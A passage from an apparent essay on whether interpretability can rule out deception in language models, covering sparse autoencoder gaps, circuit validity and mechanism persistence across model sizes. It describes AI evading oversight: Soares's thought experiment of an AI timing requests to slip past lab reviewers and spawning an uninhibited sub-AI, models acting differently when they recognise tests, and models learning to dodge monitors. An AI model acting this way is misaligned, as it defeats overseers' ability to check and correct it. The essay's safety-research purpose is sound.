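Nobody has the right answer for a real model, so researchers depend on the reproduction score, which has a further flaw. In many language models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations, because a few components take on enormous values that depend little on the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how much this flatters the score. If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variation, and the autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, then

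error outside the dominant direction ≈ overall error ÷ (1 − *w*)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, their autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models they studied, standard autoencoders missed between 12% and 33% of this variation. Removing the dominant direction before training cut this error by about a third for Qwen and by less than 5% for the other models. These autoencoders were fairly small, with four entries per dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens of text, so larger ones may well do better.

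*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect larger dictionaries to recover a growing share of a model's features, starting with the most prevalent. Features found by a small dictionary should then reappear in every larger one, and dictionaries trained on different data should match on the features common to both datasets.

If this is right, coverage will improve as researchers spend more on it, but the rarest features will be found last. This is a problem for safety because some dangerous features may be very rare. Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders for real models on 500 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a hundred million would appear about five times in that text, and a feature that matters only when a model has a real chance to escape oversight might never appear. More data would help find the first kind of feature,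 but to find the second, researchers would have to create the right situation or identify the feature without seeing it active.

### Entries that mislead

Finding a feature doesn't help with step 2 of the argument if researchers misunderstand it. Barez and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. One is feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. An entry for "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Splitting can be an improvement, but it means the list has no obvious final size.

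Feature absorption is a more serious problem. A dictionary might have an entry that seems to mean "starts with S" and activates on most such words but not on "short", because a more specific entry for "short" activates instead. Anyone using the general entry as a detector would miss those cases without any warning. If an entry for deception had gaps like this, researchers could confirm that it was inactive during a task even though the model was engaged in a particular kind of deception that had its own entry. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers some hope here too, since it predicts that large enough dictionaries will recover general and specific features together.

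It's also unclear whether a model has one correct list. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on Stanford's website, points out that many different dictionaries could reproduce the same activations perfectly with the same number of active entries, and two training runs often return different ones. Barez and colleagues report one possible remedy, in which researchers adjust the language model and the dictionary together and push the dictionary's directions towards being perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description. This method, which resembles the combined approach Elhage and colleagues suggested, changes the model that researchers are trying to understand.

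The usual tests of a dictionary's quality may not detect these problems. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some parts were fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from them. The resulting dictionaries did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their entries seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

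The result shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary's entries match the model's own features. It doesn't show that normal dictionaries are random, because the mildest handicap still allows a lot of learning. That handicap requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can do this and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

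### Reproducing the computation

Even a dictionary that reproduced every activation exactly would describe only what the network represents at one point, not how it gets from there to its next step. Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may rebuild an activation by a method the model doesn't use, and that a dictionary entry with a clear meaning may not affect what the model does next.

A transcoder comes closer to the computation. It is an auxiliary network that learns to predict the output of one of the model's components from its input, using a sparse set of features in between. But it may use a different algorithm from the original component, so if researchers find no mechanism for deception in the transcoder, the original could still contain one. Barez and colleagues suggest swapping internal values in both networks and checking that both respond the same way. They would also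 like a theoretical limit on how far the two computations can differ when their outputs agree to a given accuracy.

Circuits raise a similar difficulty. Researchers usually prefer the circuit that best preserves the model's behaviour when they switch off everything else. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that this criterion can rank a worse circuit above a better one, even when the same automated method found both and they are the same size. A circuit that preserves the model's behaviour on the test examples may also omit backup routes that the model uses in other situations.

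### The other 70 per cent

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no deception circuit. Such a circuit could still be in the 70% that the team didn't examine. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state how much they examined. They suggest writing, for example, that no deception circuit was found among the 10% of connections that ranked highest on some measure of importance, rather than that none exists.

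If the team had picked its 30% at random, even this partial search could have provided good evidence against a widely distributed mechanism. A mechanism confined to one place would escape with a probability of 70%. But a mechanism with ten parts scattered through the model would escape only if all ten parts did, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

The assumptions are too generous, though. Researchers examine the parts that their tools handle well, and they can't assume that deception is as likely to be there as elsewhere. The calculation also requires them to recognise the whole mechanism from a single part, which becomes harder the more widely it is spread across the model. If the mechanism is in one place, they would need to cover 99.9% of the model to reduce the chance of missing it to one in a thousand.

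Nobody knows how to measure this percentage either. The missing 12–33% that Delisle and Tan found is a share of the variation in activations, and a feature that contributes little to that variation might still determine whether a model obeys its overseers.

### Nanda's doubts and Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The argument was that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would have more trouble faking its internal computation, so developers have to look inside. In 2025 Nanda argued against this view. He agreed that nobody can rely on an AI's outward behaviour, but thought that people were holding interpretability to a much lower standard, even though its problems are just as deep.

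One problem is that researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against, so they can't be sure how accurate those explanations are. Another is that models seem to have a long tail of odd rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the cleaner part, but he can't be sure. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers can't read it with the available tools. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, because one good piece of evidence might be enough. To show that a model isn't misaligned, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and he asks whether that would be 90%, 99% or 99.99%.

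Nanda's conclusion covered only superintelligent systems and the methods that human researchers are likely to develop without a major breakthrough, and he said that he wasn't very confident in it. He still wanted interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since it may catch things that other methods miss. If three checks each missed one dangerous model in ten, and their failures were independent, all three would miss only one in a thousand, which would meet his tentative standard of 99.9%. But a model that is good at hiding would probably evade several checks at once, so their failures would not be independent.

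Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view through its own experiments. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce their error while using few features. In hindsight, the team found this measure hard to interpret, because nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The team now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first.

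In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition, the figure rose to about 8%. They suppressed it by subtracting the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, and Nanda says the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding was no use for this. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

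This is good evidence about how to spend the next year of research, but less direct evidence against enumerative safety. The tests in which sparse autoencoders did badly mostly involved a known target, for which a researcher can collect examples and build a detector. A complete list is meant to find what nobody knew to look for, and the Google DeepMind team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovery. In one experiment, researchers used them to extract a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model, though discovering one hidden goal is much easier than showing that there are no others.

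### Metrics, automated researchers and running only what we understand

Gao's reply in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* relies on progress being measurable, and one proposed measure tests how accurate feature descriptions are. Researchers use a feature's written description to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real activations with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still performs as well. Gao thinks few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a stricter test, because it may look no more impressive than last year's, and would like the field to reward rigour more.

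A commenter who sided with Gao added that pragmatic methods probably have a lower ceiling. They usually produce a warning signal, and developers who optimise against that signal encourage the model to hide it. Someone who understands the cause of the problem might be able to fix the cause. The commenter admits that "promising" here may mean ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems. The argument is a good reason to continue the research, but we can't tell from improving metrics whether the improvement will stop at 90% coverage or at 99.9%.

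Automated researchers could change that timetable. Nanda makes an exception for them in his argument because he doesn't feel able to predict what the equivalent of thousands of years of work by brilliant interpretability researchers would achieve, and he thinks that much work is reasonably likely to happen before superintelligence. AI systems could inspect every entry in a dictionary of millions of features, but they would also need to invent better methods, because inspecting the entries doesn't help with features that are missing from the dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that tools for reading activations don't yet give AI investigators a clear advantage over those that only test behaviour.

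Olah says that if one AI system checks another, people need a reason to trust the checker, and that relying on many of the possible reasons would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods. He would prefer humans to do the analysis, or at least to verify the important parts.

A commenter replied to Nanda by proposing to run only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could build a system from that part and leave out the other 0.1%, where a deception circuit might be. They would no longer need to show that the unexplained part was harmless. The resulting system might be good enough to do research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while people worked on the rest.

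This would solve the completeness problem if it worked, but researchers are a long way from being able to do it. Another participant knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model under study. The weight-sparse circuits published later that year did better on chosen tasks, but in models designed to be interpretable. The unexplained part might also get into the new system anyway, because a dictionary entry has an exact numerical strength as well as a label, and those numbers could carry information that isn't in the label. Leaving out the unexplained part also doesn't address a third worry, which was about what might emerge from a long tail of rules of thumb that each make sense individually.

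### The case against mechanistic explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole project rests on a mistake. They say AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts and weak connections, and that scientists don't explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

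They also argue that any summary of a model short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's remaining evidence is the record of interpretability research, whose returns so far they describe as roughly nonexistent. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, but a 2020 study found that its pictures hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter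 model Chinchilla did one task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

That seems too harsh. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also on Stanford's website, lists practical gains, including better designs for some language models that came from discovering a particular circuit. But these are engineering improvements, and nobody has yet used a mechanistic explanation to rule out a danger in a large model.

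The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq answered the argument from size in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of the field. If a polynomial with 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3 has, were fitted to the same text, it would fail on any new sentence because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 can handle new sentences, so Bushnaq thinks it must be running an algorithm with a much shorter description than its weights. He thinks researchers have looked for that algorithm in the wrong units, like someone trying to understand a laptop by asking which transistor is the web browser.

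Segerie replied that some skills may have no short description. Strong chess players, for example, memorise many endgames. Bushnaq agreed, but thought that researchers could treat such parts as a database and concentrate on how the model selects entries from it. He may be right that a description shorter than the weights exists, but it could still be billions of lines long.

The objection about human memory doesn't defeat enumerative safety. Like ARC's programme, it doesn't need an explanation that a person can hold in memory, because a computer could check the list of features. Olah also hopes that the features will form families, so that people could understand the list as they would a large but orderly database. The objection about unusual cases is more serious, because the measurements above suggest that dictionaries lose rare features first.

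Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, with methods that look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. They claim some success in making models more honest and harder to attack. But the comparison with weather has a weakness, because meteorologists can ignore individual molecules, whose movements average out. A developer who wants to rule out rare sabotage is mainly interested in exceptions to the overall pattern. Olah gives the example of the ideal gas law, which works very well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and only a theory of its molecules predicts when that will happen.

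### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

Suppose all these problems are solved. Researchers have a complete list of a model's features, every description is right, and no deception feature feeds into the model's decisions. The argument still needs step 4, the claim that deception requires a deception feature, and this is where the strategy depends on the combination premise.

A list of features is much shorter than a list of what those features can do together. One of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries, for a small Google model, had 73,728 features, which form 2.7 billion pairs and about 67 trillion groups of three. Most of these combinations are surely meaningless, but the number of useful ones grows with capability. A system that knows 100 general problem-solving moves can form a million sequences of three moves and a trillion of six. Even if its list of features stays the same,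 a system can learn more moves as its skill grows, form longer sequences when it has more time, and use tools to store results and build on them later.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument that such combinations could be dangerous. He published it in 2023 and called the problem deep deceptiveness. It was a response to people who hoped to train AI systems not to deceive, but it applies equally well to checking a list of features. It has roughly four premises:

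1. Misleading its overseers would in fact help the AI achieve its current goals.
2. A capable AI has general methods for discovering what would help, and it gets better at combining them.
3. Safeguards against deception recognise it only in certain forms, such as explicit thoughts about fooling someone.
4. Developers can't suppress the general methods without making the AI much less useful.

The conclusion is that as the AI becomes more capable, it will eventually combine harmless methods in a way that deceives its overseers and that the safeguards miss.

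Soares illustrates this with an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. People review the instructions, so long ones cause long delays. The AI tries to avoid the delays, but its training blocks any thought about getting around the reviewers. When its reasoning keeps stalling, it tries a method that has worked on other problems and translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections. Some points represent the reviewers, and the connections record how carefully each reviewer tends to check. The AI solves the abstract problem by brute force and translates the solution back into a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first.

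No step in this process is deceptive by itself. The AI uses the same methods for strategy games and for routing traffic through a network, so a researcher who found them on a list of features would correctly label them harmless. The safeguards had never needed to work on abstract networks, and making them do so might damage the AI's ability to solve ordinary network problems. In a variant, the AI decides that the task is too hard and writes another AI to do it, without copying its own inhibitions into the new one. The deception then happens in a system that the list doesn't cover.

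If Soares is right, good behaviour at a low level of capability is weak evidence of good behaviour at a higher level. A less capable system may avoid deception only because it hasn't yet found an indirect way to get the benefits of deception.

Soares supports the argument's premises with a thought experiment, not data. He calls the story fanciful and expects real AI reasoning to look stranger and less human. Mark Xu of ARC, who read a draft, wondered why the AI would need such an exotic translation when something more mundane would probably get past the safeguards. His question makes the story's details less plausible but, if anything, strengthens its conclusion.

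Premise 1 could be false. Soares names this as one of two ways to solve the problem. Developers would build an AI whose goals really wouldn't benefit from deception, so that it could freely consider whether to deceive and decide against it. But they would then need to know the AI's goals, which they couldn't learn from a list of harmless features. Premise 2 nearly describes what it means to be more capable. Premise 4 also seems likely, since few people would want an AI that couldn't look at a problem from another angle.

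This leaves premise 3, an empirical claim about safeguards that nobody has built yet. If a safeguard tracked what a thought was about, however the AI expressed it, the translation in Soares's story wouldn't be enough to escape it. Researchers don't know whether they can build such a safeguard.

### Watching how the parts work together

Some researchers reply that interpretability can go beyond individual features. In an online discussion of feature enumeration, one commenter called the strategy naive for ignoring how a model composes its features, but thought researchers should study that larger structure. If a model has general ways of solving problems, they must be somewhere in its weights, and they are probably what makes it capable. A researcher could start with a family of related features and then look for the structure that produces them.

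There is some evidence that such structure exists. Olah describes vision models in which related neurons cluster in the same branch of the network, a little like regions of a brain, and others in which families of features differ only in angle or size. He expects language models to have similar organisation but thinks superposition hides it.

In Soares's story, the AI has to turn facts about the reviewers into points and connections, and later turn the solution back into a plan for dealing with them. It must also keep a record of which point stands for which person. A monitor that could follow information about the reviewers through both translations might notice that the AI was planning around them. Soares accepts that something like this could work. He imagines developers deciding which subjects the AI may think about, and having skilled people review every new combination of ideas that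 sharply raises its expected success. But he objects that this requires much deeper knowledge of the AI's thinking than the people he was answering seemed to expect.

Barez and colleagues describe early versions of such monitors, which track how one feature influences another while a model writes its answer. The difficulties they list are the number of features to watch, false alarms from legitimate reasoning, and models that learn to avoid detection. False alarms would be a particular problem in the laboratory. An AI might wait until Thursday because more staff are available to help, or because the most careful reviewer is away. In both cases it is planning around people, using the same general methods and producing the same schedule, so the monitor would have to identify the reason for the plan to tell the two apart.

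## Whether the same mechanisms recur in larger models

Even a complete explanation of a tested model describes only that model. A claim about its successor also depends on the persistence premise, which is that the same mechanisms operate in both models.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this limit explicit by defining the field as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions. An explanation must refer to things that really exist in the network, follow causes step by step, and be open to refutation. It must also be "model-level", meaning that it explains the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as tools or the procedure for choosing each word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation's faithfulness relative to one model and one distribution of data. They use "model-level"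 to contrast models with the systems built around them, not with successors, but a claim about a successor also goes beyond a model-level explanation.

### The extrapolator's circle

Other sciences have this problem whenever they study one system to learn about another. Toxicologists give a substance to rats to find out whether it harms people, and economists try a policy in one town before recommending it to the next. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about such inferences, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the simplest approach simple induction, which means assuming that a finding carries over unless there is some reason to think it doesn't. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, that this makes extrapolation easier to justify when people know less about the two systems, because they are aware of fewer differences.

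The obvious improvement, checking that both systems have the same mechanism, leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, a difficulty that LaFollette and Shanks had raised in 1996. Khosrowi (2019) gives a schematic version in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose *X* causes *Y* through *Z* in population A, and we want to know whether *X* causes *Y* in population B. To establish that the mechanism is the same, we check that in B *X* causes *Z* and *Z* causes *Y*. But then we already know that *X* causes *Y* in B, so we didn't need to study A.

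Populations can also share part of a mechanism. Khosrowi distinguishes three kinds of difference:

- **Amounts.** A factor that strengthens the effect is more common in one population than in the other.
- **Strength or direction.** The same factor does more in one population, or does the opposite. Extra lessons might help pupils in one place and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them.
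- **Structure.** A causal link that exists in one population is missing from the other.

Correcting for the first kind of difference works only if the other two are absent, and checking for them can involve the same circular reasoning.

### Rats, mice and people

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the whole mechanism in the system they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. They can skip some of those stages if every effect of the cause has to pass through one late stage, a bottleneck. If they find the effect at the bottleneck in the target, any earlier differences didn't block it.

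Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but experiments did not find the same effect in mice. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically test aflatoxin on people, so they had to find out whether humans are more like rats or mice.

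Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Later in the process, the poison bound to DNA in rat liver cells and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better guide to humans than the mouse, and researchers could conclude this without following the whole process in a living person.

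Philosophers disagree about whether this escapes the circle. Khosrowi accepts that the method is promising but thinks it works best for explaining something that has already happened. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxin and developed cancer, so there was evidence about both. There is no such evidence yet for the effect of a new intervention. If nobody has handed out mosquito nets in a region, existing data on malaria there won't show whether people would hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Researchers can still test parts of the process, for instance by checking whether the nets' insecticide kills local mosquitoes.

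### The same method for two networks

Trott thinks that many problems in language-model research are really about the limits of extrapolation, but doesn't work out how to trace a process across two networks. Steel's method suggests a procedure like this:

1. Researchers trace a mechanism from beginning to end in the smaller model.
2. They identify the stages most likely to differ in the larger one, and a late stage that everything earlier has to pass through.
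3. In the larger model, they vary the input and check only whether that late stage responds in the same way and has the same effect on the output.

The third step takes much less work than explaining the larger model from scratch. But the procedure needs a bottleneck, and language models have few. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a shared stream that all later components can read, so information can usually get around any particular part. Checking one late stage may therefore confirm that a known route still works but miss a second one.

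The procedure also requires a larger model for comparison. If developers have trained the successor but can't safely expose it to dangerous inputs, they can still examine its parts on safe inputs and change its activations directly, much as the aflatoxin researchers could study human cells but couldn't poison people. However, records of the successor's ordinary behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to escape oversight if it has never had one. If the successor doesn't exist yet, researchers can only look at existing models of increasing size and ask whether the pattern is regular enough to extend.

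### From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

The most direct evidence of this sort comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), a study of Pythia, a family of open language models that share an architecture and training data but differ in size. Pythia's developers saved 154 snapshots of each model as it trained on 300 billion tokens. For each of four tasks, Tigges and colleagues searched many of the snapshots from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

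They looked most closely at a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The algorithm has three steps:

1. Some attention heads detect that a name has occurred before.
2. Others use this to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output, while other heads push down the probability of the repeated one.

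Once this algorithm had formed, it stayed in place for the rest of training. Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In their measurements, generally more than 50% of the relevant effect went through each step, and more than 70% went through the last. The name movers appeared at similar points in training whatever the model's size, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens.

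The parts that carried out the algorithm were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which helped to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", faded towards the end of training just as a head in a later layer took over. The model did its tasks about as well after these changes as before. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, and the smallest model that could do the IOI task lacked one type of head found in the others.

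Pythia also differed from GPT-2, the model in which researchers first found the IOI circuit, in how some heads affected performance. Both models have heads that suppress names already mentioned. In GPT-2 these heads made performance worse because they suppressed the correct name, but in Pythia they improved it because they suppressed the wrong one. This resembles Khosrowi's example of the extra lessons, since the same behavior had opposite effects in the two models. Someone who found these heads in Pythia and assumed they had the same effect as in GPT-2 would have been wrong.

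Tigges and colleagues found evidence that mechanisms persist in larger models, but they deliberately chose tasks that small models can learn, and all but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well. They showed that a model can keep its old way of doing something simple while it gets better at other things. They didn't test whether a model keeps its method for a task when it gets much better at that task, which is the case that matters most for a claim about dangerous capabilities. They say that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, may well show a different pattern.

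### What counts as the same mechanism

These results also depend on what "the same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- They perform the same function.
- They develop at a similar point in training.
- They occupy similar positions in the network.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
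- They correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

The first is the minimum requirement, and the others can strengthen the case. Trott tested two of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens in nearly every model. The curves showing their development had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. But the heads' positions varied considerably. In the smallest model, they could form in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed.

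Researchers can predict fairly well when such a head will appear, but not where. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the regularity in timing doesn't show that they perform the same function.

If position is a poor guide, two circuits that look different might still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to continue with D. They kept the task fixed but varied how common the tokens were in the training data, and used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

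Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common tokens worked about equally well on the other kinds of token, although their different connections made them look specialised. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches under identical conditions also returned different circuits, so the method seems to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections. The tests can detect real differences, because they distinguished two separate rules that the researchers had trained six small networks to use.

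Researchers can also wrongly conclude that models share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for different variants of what researchers would call a single task. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. In all three models studied, some pairs of IOI variants had circuits that each failed on the other variant's examples. This weakens the evidence from Pythia somewhat, because Tigges and colleagues used only 70 IOI sentences, all from one generator. The Pythia models may process that type of sentence in the same way but differ on others.

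Even the amount of overlap can depend on how it is measured. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two appeared to use many of the same attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them to include. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections between components instead of heads, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance.

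Counting the parts that two models share is therefore a bad way to test whether a mechanism persists, because it can overstate or understate persistence. Checking whether an explanation of one model predicts what happens in another is more informative, but it is harder and can be done only with models that already exist.

### Universal features and converging representations

Some researchers hope that similar features and circuits occur across models and tasks, an idea that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe in *Unboxing the Black Box* as the universality hypothesis. If it is true, findings from small models might carry over to the largest ones. *Zoom In* describes the strongest version, a periodic table of features that researchers could look up in every new model. It also describes the alternative, in which researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that those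 models stopped changing every year.

Comparisons of individual neurons give this hypothesis little support. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a counterpart in the other models. Features could still be universal, though, because two models could spread the same feature over their neurons in different ways.

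In their Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and train on more data, because they are all modelling the same reality. Trott suggests that if this is true, better language models might also settle on more similar mechanisms. In Trott's own data, the development of the attention heads was more closely aligned between larger models than between smaller ones. This fits the idea, but the data cover only one simple type of head in models of up to 410 million parameters.

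This would strongly support the persistence premise, because the evidence for it would become stronger as models became more capable. But models with similar representations can still use different mechanisms, as they do in one well-understood example.

### Two ways to add on a circle

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, describes two algorithms that networks can learn for this task. In both, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. The two numbers being added correspond to angles α and β, and the correct answer is the point at angle α + β.

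In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates, using the school formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

In the Pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint of the two points. This midpoint has the coordinates

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies on the line through the centre at angle (α + β)/2, and the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains it. The factor in front gives the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, that distance is close to zero and the signal almost vanishes. Networks can compensate by using several circles at once, with the numbers arranged differently on each.

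Both algorithms can get every sum right, and both use circular representations, so test scores and the way the networks represent numbers may not be enough to tell them apart. But the Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock algorithm lacks, so an explanation of one would give wrong predictions about which sums the other is least certain about. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and that some networks learned several in parallel.

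Networks trained on some other tasks vary less in how they solve them. Gross and colleagues trained 151 Max-of-K networks from different starting points, and all of them found the largest number in the same way. We can't yet predict which tasks will resemble Max-of-K and which will resemble clock arithmetic, and both examples involve tiny networks.

For language models, evidence about random seeds is mixed. Van der Wal and colleagues, who released the extra versions of Pythia that Trott used, reported in 2025 that most of fifty training runs developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review work suggesting that chance matters more when an ability is only just within a model's reach. Runs that differ only in their seed can then fall into separate groups, which generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms. This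 is a problem for developers worried about a new capability, because the models that interest them are the ones that have just acquired it.

Random seeds also affect the tools researchers use to study models. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders from different seeds on the same model, Llama 3 8B. In one comparison, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. The model was identical, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders. Researchers who trained one autoencoder on a small model and another on its successor would therefore find many mismatched features even if nothing in the model had changed.

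### When the recipe changes

The Pythia models share a training recipe, so they can't show what happens when developers replace it. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a more demanding case, in which developers turn an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model by training it further. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while masked diffusion models start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over several passes. Developers made the diffusion model Dream, for example, by further training Alibaba's Qwen.

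On the IOI task, the most important connections in Qwen and Dream had an overlap score of only 0.193. But when the researchers disabled the shared connections, accuracy fell to 28.1%, whereas disabling the same number of unshared connections left it at about 92%. Dream still relied heavily on a small set of connections it shared with Qwen, even though it produced text in a completely different way. This is evidence that the mechanism persisted, and it would have been easy to miss from the overlap score alone.

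But on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown and on filling gaps in a text, the important components shifted towards earlier layers after the conversion. Dream also inherited Qwen's weights, so it started with the old mechanisms, which a model trained from scratch on a new recipe would not have at the start. Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers, and Barez and colleagues list whether findings transfer to other architectures among the field's open problems.

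Researchers can compare models that don't share an ancestor by using a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features for both models. This avoids training two separate dictionaries, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply the method to models with different architectures. It compared Meta's Llama with Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

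To test whether the crosscoder's shared dictionary was meaningful, researchers took a direction in Llama's activations that causes it to flatter the user, and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen. They had found this direction without the crosscoder, and it didn't closely match any single feature in the dictionary. Adding the translated direction caused Qwen to flatter the user in a similar way. Different companies trained the two models separately, so this is fairly strong evidence that the models organise at least some concepts alike.

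A crosscoder comparison doesn't measure how much two models share. A standard crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces its error more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken corrected for this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. But they chose the size of the reserved part, 5% in the main comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. In tests on artificial data with known answers, their version found more of the features that belonged to only one model, but it usually also produced more false positives.

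In the reserved parts, one feature in Qwen controlled whether the model censored its answers and followed the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. One in Llama led it to assert American superiority, and one in GPT-OSS made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers selected these as meaningful examples, so most differences may not be like them. Still, all three concern what a model is disposed to say or refuse, and safety claims are usually about such dispositions, whereas the evidence that mechanisms persist is mostly about grammar, copying and names.

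The models compared are also broadly similar in ability. It would be more useful to follow one mechanism through successive generations of a leading company's models, but outsiders can't do this because these companies keep the weights of their best models private.

### What a recurring algorithm supports

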